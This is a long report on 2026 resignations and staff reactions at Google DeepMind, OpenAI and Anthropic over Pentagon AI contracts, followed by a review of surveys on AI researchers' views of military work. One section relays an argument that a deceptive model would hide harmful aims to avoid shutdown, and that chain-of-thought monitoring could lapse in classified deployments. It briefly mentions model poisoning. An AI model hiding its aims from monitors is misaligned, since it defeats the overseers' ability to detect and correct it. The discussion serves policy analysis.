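The second part was a review body to advise on contracts. The chief scientist would choose its members, and the cloud division would get two of the seven seats. Members would step aside only from deals they had worked on, and the body could delay a contract for no more than ten days. Its advice would go privately to Dean and Pichai. They could overrule it, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would record that they had. Before closing the body, Google would have to give notice and disclose any violations the body had found that Google had not fixed. Turner had seen the 2018 pledge vanish from a web page, and he wanted to make sure nobody could remove the new safeguards as quietly. He also included provisions he was willing to give up in negotiation, such as a right to take disputes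 to Alphabet's board.

A legal expert on the military's use of AI told him the proposal was "actually pretty good". It would have made a bad contract more embarrassing to sign but would not have blocked it. Its effect depended on how much Google's leaders minded their staff knowing about such a contract.

At lunch with Dean on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not reply, and when Turner followed up, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon had set a deadline of 8 July for getting "any lawful use" language into its contracts, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He had not received an evaluation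 when Google signed.

Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he never heard about. Hassabis may also have been unreceptive. In the shorter version of the essay, published in Transformer, Turner quotes Hassabis telling his biographer that he had once wanted safeguards that did not depend on trust, but had decided to put his energy into "creating real trust" instead.

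The proposal's weakness was that it depended on the chief scientist, who would appoint the body. Turner thought the chief scientist needed to be reasonable only until the members were in place. Dean left Google in August, less than five months after their lunch, so there would have been little time to appoint them.

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would still have supplied its models. He hoped that Google would then have walked away, and that by showing its independence early, it might have brought OpenAI and Anthropic into a coalition. That is possible, but the Pentagon had other suppliers, as it did after Maven.

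### What the agreement cost in safety research

Turner's account of his motives makes the agreement's effect hard to measure. He thinks he would have stayed "a few more months" if Google had not signed, which would mean DeepMind lost a few months of one researcher's work because of the agreement. But he also writes that he began to think about leaving in February, when he realized that Google would probably sign, and that this led him to wonder whether he could do better safety work elsewhere. Without the prospect of an agreement, he might have stayed much longer. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay.

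Near the end of the essay, Turner argues that the agreement also raises the risk of an AI catastrophe. Before deploying a very capable system, a developer should write a safety case, a documented argument that the system will not cause catastrophic harm. Turner expects any credible safety case from DeepMind to rely heavily on monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model with harmful aims would have reason to hide them, since people would otherwise shut it off. Its written reasoning is incomplete, but it is one of the best places to catch deception.

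However, someone with the right training has to read that reasoning. Turner believes that Gemini will run on servers inside a secure military facility that sends nothing back to Google. He doesn't want Google's engineers reading military secrets, but he complains that the armed forces will not, by default, have their own people trained to read the model's reasoning. A deceptive model would then be overseen least where it had access to powerful officials and important infrastructure.

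The argument depends on several things that outsiders can't check. Turner is guessing about the servers, because managers told staff only that the Pentagon would have "API access", meaning it would send requests to the model through a software interface. The armed forces could train monitors, and he hopes they will, with help from the government's AI testing center. OpenAI's promise to keep its filters running and involve cleared staff suggests that classified deployments can be monitored. Still, if he is right about the default, even a safety researcher who doesn't object to the military would have reason to oppose the agreement as written.

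But this did not move Turner to act. He describes anger over Pretti's death and a phone reminder that regularly showed him Pretti's picture. He is the only safety researcher known to have left Google over the agreement, and his reasons were mainly moral ones that colleagues in any job could share.

### René Mayrhofer

In July, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement: René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Android, Google's phone operating system. Mayrhofer, who is also a professor at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, resigned in June in an internal note titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". His decision had become "unavoidable", according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Turner understood that Mayrhofer would work out his notice until August.

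Mayrhofer worked on protecting phones from attackers, which is information security, so he does not count as a safety researcher. But his resignation over the agreement bears on the claim that defense work attracts security-minded people to a lab. One case can't refute that claim, though it shows that someone used to expecting adversaries at work may still be uncomfortable with a military customer.

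### Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, criticized the agreement as soon as it became public. In April he told Business Insider that he was "incredibly ashamed" and that the contract was a "worst-case version" of what employees had feared. While still at the company he wrote an essay called *Trust is not Governance*, and when he left in October he again complained about the company's lack of control. Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Kirsch is best known for research on active learning, in which a model selects the examples that would teach it the most. He was therefore probably not a safety researcher, meaning someone whose main job is to prevent harm by AI systems, but his objection was close to Turner's.

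Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 and considered it a dream company. Her doubts began when she learned of Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel. In April, according to IBTimes UK, she complained that managers asked staff to trust the leadership but left everything "very broad". Biddle reports that she stopped work the day after the Pentagon agreement became public, using sick leave and vacation days. She resigned in October.

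In her farewell letter, she urged her colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in the present world would do net harm. Her objection is much broader than Turner's or Kirsch's because it could still apply to a lab that had given up every military contract.

Biddle contrasts Liguori with a "wave" of other AI researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Those fears are closer to the subject of safety research than hers were, and he does not attribute that wave to military contracts. A count of safety-minded departures in 2026 would therefore include many that had little to do with defense work.

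Kirsch and Liguori both objected in April and left about six months later, so a count of resignations in the weeks after the agreement would have missed them. But other events in those six months could have influenced their decisions to leave, including the change of leadership at DeepMind in August.

### Jeff Dean

Dean's departure would be the most important of all if the agreement had caused it. On 5 August, Google announced that he and several colleagues were leaving to start a company, and that Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai presented the changes at DeepMind as a way to speed up its work and stay focused on the frontier of AI.

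No public evidence connects Dean's decision to leave with the Pentagon. Turner says so in a note he added to his essay, though he also praises Dean for honoring his 2018 pledge by leaving. Google is investing in the new company, which would be odd if Dean had resigned in protest. There were also other reasons to leave. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google's flagship model was months behind schedule and that top researchers were leaving for rivals. It lists the resignations over the Pentagon agreement as another source of pressure, but does not count Dean's among them.

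## What happened to staff when OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic refused?

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and two senior people left the company within eight days. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in the robotics division, said she was quitting over the agreement. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, gave other reasons and went to Anthropic, which had just refused the Pentagon's terms. Neither was a safety researcher. Several OpenAI safety researchers commented publicly on the agreement while still employed there, at least one of them harshly.

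### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its two red lines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". The Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut its model, Claude, out of military systems. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defense, to force the company to drop its limits. Amodei pointed out that the government could hardly call Claude both a security risk and essential to national security, and he refused on 26 February.

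The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held an all-hands meeting just after Trump's order and announced its own agreement a few hours later. Most of its staff therefore had an afternoon, at best, to react before the agreement became public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, Jeremy Lewin, a government official, wrote on X that OpenAI and xAI had both accepted a compromise that Anthropic had rejected.

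On 6 March the Pentagon gave its officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so a defense contractor could still use Claude for other work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). It won the first case in August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). It lost the second on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk designation made under the other law. The majority held that Claude's restrictions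 and the unsettled contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling and the second designation both stand.

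The government is also divided over the blacklist. In September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed it despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). When Anthropic filed to go public in October, it warned investors that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay buying or not buy at all (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Managers at other labs can read those warnings too, and the appeals court's ruling makes firm red lines riskier to keep, even if they help a company recruit.

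### What OpenAI's researchers said

Gizmodo reported that 96 OpenAI employees had signed the open letter backing Anthropic's red lines before OpenAI announced its agreement. They were a small share of OpenAI's thousands of staff, but they had publicly endorsed limits that their employer was about to negotiate for itself.

Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, criticized the company on X for letting the military use its technology for "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing", Fortune (2026) reported. The contract's wording helps explain his complaint. According to OpenAI, its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read literally, this forbids only what another rule already forbids, so it would not stop OpenAI's models from directing a weapon that the law and Pentagon policy allowed to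 fire without human control.

OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not weaken it. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, likewise said that "applicable law" meant the law at the time of signing. This addresses the worry that the Pentagon might rewrite its own rules, but not Amodei's complaint that the present rules on surveillance are too loose.

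Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, asked for independent legal counsel. The company had published only extracts of the contract, and other staff and outside analysts also wanted independent lawyers to read all of it and tell concerned employees what it allowed. Wang was asking for something like the usual standard of evidence in safety research, where a few selected test results would not normally be enough to show that a model is safe.

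Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher and computer scientist who works on alignment, gave a qualified defense of the deal in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He thinks lethal autonomous weapons are a very bad idea given the current state of alignment, and he was glad that the contract prohibited using the models to direct them. But he gave the company little credit for the prohibition because he doesn't think the deal would have produced such weapons anyway. Drone makers want autonomy mainly so that a drone can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, and a drone that has lost its link can't use a model in a distant data center. Barak was more worried that the contract did not rule out mass surveillance of people outside the United States.

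Readers of Barak's essay on the forum LessWrong asked whether he had read the full contract and, if not, how he could be so sure of what it permitted. They also argued about the filters that OpenAI runs around its models. Mass surveillance takes a huge number of requests, so filters that catch only some of them might still prevent it. But one reader objected that if OpenAI relied on filters without a legal right to back them up, the Pentagon would have every reason to evade them.

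Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he did not think "this deal was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people saw the post. Someone can judge that the deal's drawbacks outweighed its benefits without objecting to the military as a customer. One employee told Gold that many colleagues accepted working with the government but felt the company had rushed this deal.

### The amended contract

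Over the weekend, Altman and other OpenAI executives took questions on X, which Fortune thought was partly an effort to calm their own employees. Altman also told staff in a memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). He said he had been trying to prevent a worse outcome. While defending the deal internally, he called the backlash "really painful" (TBPN Digest, 2026).

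On 2 March, three days after the agreement, OpenAI published new contract language. It made two substantial changes:

- The Pentagon may not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and this includes tracking them with data bought from commercial sellers, such as phone locations.
- The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, among them the National Security Agency, may not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

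Nolan, citing The Atlantic, writes that Anthropic had sought guarantees similar to the first change, and that its insistence on them was one of the main reasons its talks collapsed. So after a weekend of criticism, the Pentagon gave OpenAI terms close to those it had been unwilling to agree on with Anthropic. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new text "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for argument about whether the text protects Americans whose data the military collects while surveilling someone else.

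OpenAI's staff can claim some of the credit for the change to the Pentagon contract, but the company was also under pressure from outside. Customers were calling for a boycott, Claude had risen to the top of Apple's App Store, and activists had chalked "Where are your redlines?" on the sidewalk outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Nobody outside the company can say how much each of these influenced Altman. OpenAI's critics got the signed contract changed within three days, while Google's staff needed about three months in 2018 to stop a renewal.

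It is harder to tell whether the amendment kept anyone from leaving. The best hint comes from Barak, who wrote on 3 March, after the intelligence agencies had been excluded from the deal. He agreed that it was best to start with easier cases because those agencies do the most sensitive work, and said their exclusion somewhat eased his worry about surveillance abroad. The amendment made the deal more acceptable to at least one alignment researcher, but he did not say he would have resigned without it. Kalinowski still resigned five days after the amendment.

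### Kalinowski's complaint

Kalinowski joined OpenAI in November 2024. She built up its robotics program, including a San Francisco lab where about 100 people collected data to train a robotic arm to do household tasks, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 7 March that she had resigned.

She did not object to defense work. In a post quoted by Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she wrote that "AI has an important role in national security" but that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight, and lethal autonomy without human authorization, "deserved more deliberation than they got". In a second post she called the matter "a governance concern first and foremost" and said the company had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails.

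Some accounts made Kalinowski's criticism sound stronger. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal* reports her as saying the deal crossed ethical lines, but in the posts it quotes, she says only that the company had not thought hard enough about where the lines were. She also expressed deep respect for Altman and pride in her team's work.

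If Kalinowski's account is complete, OpenAI might have kept her by waiting a few weeks and setting limits in writing. That would have been a far smaller concession than anything that could have satisfied Liguori at Google. Amending the contract's wording afterwards could not meet Kalinowski's complaint, which was about the lack of deliberation before the announcement.

### Schwarzer's move to Anthropic

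Schwarzer announced his departure a few days before Kalinowski did. He wrote that he had been thinking about returning to technical research "for quite some time" and would work at Anthropic on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. He also wanted to rejoin people he trusted who had moved there over the previous couple of years, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). Those moves began well before the Pentagon dispute.

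Two phrases in his post may refer to the dispute. He praised Anthropic's "talent, research taste and values", and he looked forward to supporting his friends there "at this important time". He probably had the Pentagon at least partly in mind when he wrote the second phrase in early March 2026. But he did not mention the deal or criticize OpenAI, and he said his old team would do well without him. A senior person joining a competitor has good reasons to be tactful, so his silence does not show that the deal was irrelevant to him. At most, the deal may have determined the timing of a move he already wanted to make.

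Schwarzer's move matters little for safety research, whether or not the agreement prompted it. He left to do hands-on work on reinforcement learning, which labs use mainly to make models more capable. OpenAI lost a research manager and Anthropic gained a researcher, but the number of people studying the dangers of either company's models did not obviously change.

### Anthropic's own defense work

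Anthropic also did military work, so joining it was not a way to avoid working for a military supplier. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies, and the Pentagon contract followed in July 2025. Amodei wrote that by the time of the dispute, the armed forces were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and that Anthropic had built custom models for national security customers. The contract records that Biddle obtained show Anthropic working as closely with the military as the other three companies.

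Palantir had built Claude into Maven Smart System. After the blacklisting, US forces kept using Claude to rank targets in Iran while they waited for a replacement, according to Paige McNamee's summary of Washington Post reporting for the news site Capital Brief. Amodei did not object, and he offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the changeover, with help from Anthropic's engineers, so that troops would not lose the tools in the middle of a war.

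Anthropic's red line on weapons is less absolute than many of its admirers may think. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy and wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical". He objected that today's models are not reliable enough and that the necessary oversight does not exist yet. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. That offer would trouble a researcher who refuses on principle to help build autonomous weapons, though one who worries mainly about unreliable models might welcome it as a safety project.

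Anthropic's earlier defense work affected who was working there in February 2026. Employees who objected to any military use of Claude had a reason to leave from November 2024 on, when no national dispute was drawing press attention. Candidates with the same objection could have turned the company down. Those who stayed or joined after the Palantir announcement had generally either accepted the work or decided they could live with it. A count of departures that begins with the refusal would miss any employees or candidates Anthropic lost over the earlier decision.

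### Two departures from Anthropic with other causes

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left on 9 February 2026, less than three weeks before the refusal, and planned to study poetry. He had studied why models flatter their users and had worked on defenses against people using AI to make biological weapons. He did not mention the Pentagon in his public resignation letter. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from many connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is for people and organizations to let their values govern what they do.

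If Sharma had worked at OpenAI and published the same letter in the first week of March, reporters would very likely have listed him with Kalinowski, and his sentence about values would have seemed to be about the contract. People have interpreted Schwarzer's one word about values in the same way.

Yao Shunyu, a physicist by training who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, left for Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2025. (Another researcher of the same name went from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent.) He wrote on his blog that about 40 percent of his decision was due to Anthropic's statements about China, which it had grouped with "adversarial" nations, and the rest to internal matters he would not describe. He also wrote that most people at Anthropic probably disagreed with that language.

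Yao's case is indirectly related to military contracts. When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, his statement cited Anthropic's record against China as proof of its patriotism. He wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A lab that presents itself as a defender of American power may lose people who don't object to any contract clause, particularly if they come from the country it treats as the adversary. It is unusual for someone who left to estimate how much politics contributed, as Yao did with his figure of 40 percent. But he was not a safety researcher, and one person's estimate is weak evidence for a general rule.

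### The employees' court brief

Thirty-seven people from OpenAI and Google signed the March court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner counted 18 from DeepMind, so at most 19 came from OpenAI. The signers argued that the designation would damage the American AI industry, and that without laws on the subject, the limits developers place on their own systems are an important protection against misuse.

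Those 19 did not necessarily object to OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI itself opposed the designation and says it told the government so. Some of its vice presidents had signed a separate letter against the designation, according to Gizmodo. An OpenAI employee could therefore sign the brief, agree with management that the government should not punish Anthropic, and still approve of the company's own contract. The second argument, about developers' limits, is closer to a criticism of "all lawful purposes", though OpenAI would say its contract has such limits.

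### Anthropic's advantage in hiring

In *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*, Bobrowsky (2026) called Anthropic's gain in the competition for talent "a momentary advantage". She names Kalinowski and Schwarzer as examples and writes that they left "citing values and principles". Only Schwarzer joined Anthropic. Kalinowski said she would take some time off and then continue working on "responsible physical AI".

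The two cases are therefore evidence of only one move to Anthropic, by a man who had long wanted to change jobs. Bobrowsky may well still be right, because a reporter who covers these companies hears from recruiters and candidates who never post on X. Her word "momentary" is sensible, since she was writing less than two weeks after the refusal, when public goodwill toward Anthropic was at its height. Any lasting effect would have to appear in staff moves between the labs over the following months.

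Even a lasting advantage for Anthropic would be hard to attribute to its red lines. The company was growing fast and moving toward a public offering, which makes an offer of stock attractive to candidates with no opinion about the Pentagon. Former OpenAI employees had founded it, and it had a reputation for taking safety seriously before the Pentagon asked it to remove a safeguard. The refusal also brought in customers, so someone who joined in April might have come because of the principle or because the company was suddenly doing very well.

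Comparing the two companies also can't show what happens when a lab takes up defense work, since both had already done so. They differed over the terms and how they reached them. The public evidence from OpenAI on those differences is fairly consistent. Gao, Wang and Kalinowski all complained about the limits or how the company had set them, and none of their complaints required OpenAI to give up the Pentagon as a customer. People who object to all military work may also have been at OpenAI and kept quiet, or may have left long before.

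Google provides a rough check on whether a contract's terms affect resignations. It later accepted looser terms than OpenAI's and did not amend them under pressure. Four of its employees have resigned and publicly blamed its military work, compared with one at OpenAI. That fits the idea that terms matter, but Google has many times more employees than OpenAI, and Liguori, one of the four, would have objected to OpenAI's contract as well.

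## What do surveys say AI researchers object to?

Surveys suggest that most AI professionals would accept some work for the military, and that they object most to machines killing people without a human decision. The surveys reach some of the majority who neither resign over military work nor post about it on X. However, the most detailed ones date from 2019 to 2021 and had low response rates, and none reports the views of safety researchers separately.

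### Recent surveys

No public survey appears to have asked frontier lab staff about defense work since the disputes of 2026 began. The newest large survey of AI researchers with a question about the military comes from University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes responses collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. The 7.6 percent response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analyzed responses came from about 4 percent of those invited.

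The team asked researchers how government funding should change in different areas of AI. Researchers were much more enthusiastic about funding health care and education than military AI. This is a weak measure of objection to defense work, because someone who would be happy to work on a Pentagon contract may still think military AI has enough funding.

In another question, answered in mid-2024, the researchers wrote down the one thing that worried them most about AI, and few named war. About 11 percent named malicious use, and one of them counted armed forces among the bad actors. Only 0.2 percent of answers fell under international competition and conflict.

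The closest thing to evidence from lab staff in 2026 is the open letter supporting Anthropic. More than 330 employees of DeepMind and OpenAI had signed by 27 February, some anonymously, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). The signatures don't show how many of their colleagues disagreed, because those who didn't sign may instead have feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

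IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on a survey of national security professionals, including retired generals and admirals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Worry about catastrophe therefore extends beyond the labs, but the survey doesn't show whether lab researchers want to work with national security professionals.

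### Willingness depends on the project

The best evidence on who would take part in defense work is still a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Between March and May 2020, CSET emailed about 4,000 people who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas, and 160 of them (4 percent) responded. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), the report on the survey, takes its title from one respondent's best reason for taking a Pentagon contract and another's best reason for refusing one.

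Asked how they felt in general about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and under a quarter negative. But a general question leaves people to imagine the project for themselves. CSET therefore ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five contracts that their employer was considering:

- predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States;
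- the same, with US allies, for disaster relief around the world;
- augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in US combat operations;
- the same headsets, as part of a project with allies;
- software for the Pentagon's back-office administration.

Of the 21 people who read about disaster relief in the United States, 18 were willing to work on it, as were 21 of the 26 who read about the global version. Only 8 of the 19 people (42 percent) who read about headsets for US combat were willing. Willingness did not differ significantly between American and international projects. Across all five contracts, 64 percent of respondents were willing.

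These groups are so small that the figure would have been 58 percent if three more people had accepted the headsets. But when Aiken and colleagues combined the two versions of each project, the gap between disaster relief and the battlefield was too large to attribute to chance.

The battlefield contract was also fairly mild, since a headset does not select targets or fire at them. People might have been much less willing to work on targeting software, and the experiment cannot show how many would help build an autonomous weapon. It also did not include surveillance, although some respondents named mass surveillance, unprompted, as a harm they did not want to contribute to.

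### Killing without a human decision

The survey behind RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* asked software engineers and other technical staff directly about lethal force. They read scenarios in which the military used AI and said how comfortable they were with each. RAND received 1,178 responses in 2021, a response rate of 1.1 percent, according to CSET's later comparison of the two surveys.

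A large majority of respondents were comfortable with AI that audited accounts, helped in natural disasters, managed battlefield supplies or used force to intercept unmanned weapons. But 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without human supervision. Many were also uneasy about AI recommending a lethal strike for a human to approve, which is closer to how the armed forces use AI today.

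RAND's summary of its findings, reprinted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, gives a lower figure for discomfort with lethal uses of AI in general, about a third of respondents at three large technology companies. Nearly 90 percent of the people RAND surveyed supported using military force for defense, so few were pacifists.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers around the world, published in 2021 as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers overwhelmingly opposed others in their field working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military applications, especially logistics.

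The American public has much the same objection as AI researchers. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults in which 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans. Objecting to autonomous killing is therefore not particular to safety researchers, and a lab that agreed to it would probably upset people in every department.

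### What respondents say they would do

CSET also asked what people would consider doing if their employer bid for the contract they had read about. Across the five contracts, 36 percent would express interest in joining the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid working on it. For the headset contract, avoiding the project was the most common answer, and some people would raise concerns with a superior. Very few respondents considered protesting or speaking out publicly, or resigning or threatening to resign.

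Most of the actions people considered in response to the headsets, and even to the back-office software, were against the bid. This is partly because of the list of options, which Aiken and colleagues acknowledge contained more ways to oppose a bid than to support one.

Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question, but only of researchers who opposed a given military use. Avoiding the project was again the most common answer, followed by expressing concern. The results of both surveys are consistent with what happened in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Maven and about 13 resigned.

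Still, respondents were predicting what they would do in a hypothetical situation. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. If that is common, fewer people will speak to a superior than say they would. A real contract during a war might also provoke more protest than a survey's paragraph about headsets, particularly among staff who train general-purpose models and can't avoid military work by changing teams.

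CSET asked 72 people whether concerns about working with the Pentagon had ever affected their professional decisions. The effects they reported most often were on where to work and which projects to join. But respondents whose employers had received Pentagon contracts since 2015, according to federal records, held much the same views as the others, which suggests that objectors don't consistently avoid military suppliers. Many of these respondents may not have known about the contracts, since only 17 percent said they always knew who funded their projects.

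### What would make them more willing

When CSET asked for the most convincing reason not to work on a Pentagon contract, 59 percent of respondents wrote about causing harm, which explains why the project matters so much to them. Others mentioned limits on publishing, money or bureaucracy. Seven people said there was no convincing reason to refuse.

AI researchers with negative views of Pentagon work overwhelmingly cited discomfort with how the Pentagon would use their work, while those with positive views were more likely to complain about underfunded projects and security clearances. A lab could ease the second group's complaints by handling the paperwork well, but that would not address the first group's discomfort with how their work would be used.

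Respondents' reasons for accepting defense work differed depending on how the survey asked. Interesting problems came top when they chose from a list, and Catherine Aiken told a reporter that the biggest draw was "doing cutting-edge research on complex problems", according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020). When respondents wrote their own answers, about 65 percent mentioned doing good, often for their country, and 40 percent mentioned research or funding. People may give nobler reasons in their own words, or the list may have left out the kinds of good they had in mind, as Aiken and colleagues suggest.

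CSET then asked 133 people what would make them more willing to do defense work. The most common choice was the chance to provide a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief. A majority also chose funding limited to basic research. Just over 40 percent chose defensive applications, and similar shares chose a stronger Pentagon commitment to safety and security, or to dealing with privacy and bias.

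People with negative views of Pentagon work differed sharply from those with positive views on two points. Of the 33 with negative views, 45 percent would be more willing to do administrative or non-combat work, compared with 25 percent of those with positive views. A growing foreign threat would make 40 percent of the positive group more willing, but only three of the 33 in the negative group. Amodei and Hassabis have both defended military work by pointing to competition with authoritarian states. In this sample, that argument mostly persuaded people who already had positive views of Pentagon work.

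Some respondents said that written ethical principles made them more willing to do defense work. The Pentagon adopted five such principles for AI in February 2020, shortly before the survey. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the Maven dispute might have ended differently if the principles had existed earlier. Two-thirds of the respondents had never heard of them. After CSET gave them a link to the text, over half said it did not change their willingness, and almost all the rest said it made them more willing.

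This partly supports Shanahan, but the customer had written these principles for itself. CSET did not ask about limits that an employer could enforce, which many staff at OpenAI and Google wanted in 2026.

### Refusing all military work

Some researchers would refuse even the basic research that most of CSET's respondents found attractive. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) urge their colleagues in AI to avoid all military funding and collaboration. Both work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They start from the belief that killing a human being is always a profound and irreparable harm.

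Some critics argue that researchers who never work on weapons still contribute to the system that produces them, and benefit through grants, salary and status. They cite a study of Pentagon grant announcements from 2007 to 2023 by Widder and colleagues, who concluded that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral cover while drawing them into a military agenda. Some announcements judged proposals partly on whether they would train students for the defense workforce. People who accept this argument object to military funding even when it is restricted to basic research.

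Better contract terms could not satisfy Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who suggest that researchers who can't avoid military money look for ways to sabotage the military agenda through collective action. That is close to Emil Michael's fear that a rogue developer might poison a model.

CSET's experiment suggests that at most about 17 percent of its respondents objected to all work for the Pentagon. Of the 47 people who read about a disaster relief project that involved predicting storms, eight did not say they were willing to work on it. Anyone in that group who objected to all Pentagon work should be among the eight. Some of the eight may just have found the project dull, so the share who objected to all Pentagon work was probably lower. Of the 19 people who read about headsets for US combat, 11 did not say they were willing.

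Distrust makes the two kinds of objection hard to tell apart. One respondent's instinct was to "assume the work would be used for purposes I don't agree with" unless shown that a project was an exception. This person objects only to particular uses but would turn down most contracts, because they don't trust the customer's account of how it will use the work. Terms that allow "any lawful use" would make such a person very hard to convince.

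### Why the results differ

The surveys differ in whom they reached and what they asked, so their percentages are not estimates of the same thing.

| Survey | Year | Who answered | Response rate | What it asked about military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Machine-learning researchers, 80 percent of them in academia | 17% | Whether researchers should work on particular uses |
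| Aiken and colleagues | 2020 | AI-skilled staff at US companies | 4% | Whether respondents would work on a particular contract |
| RAND | 2021 | Engineers at technology and defense companies, and computer science alumni | 1.1% | How comfortable respondents were with particular uses |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Authors of AI papers, 77 percent of them at universities or research organizations | 7.6% | How government funding should change |

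CSET points out in its comparison that being comfortable with a project is a lower bar than being willing to work on it. An engineer can be comfortable with the army using AI to manage its supplies and still not want to spend two years on the software. People also sometimes do work that makes them uncomfortable if the pay is good enough.

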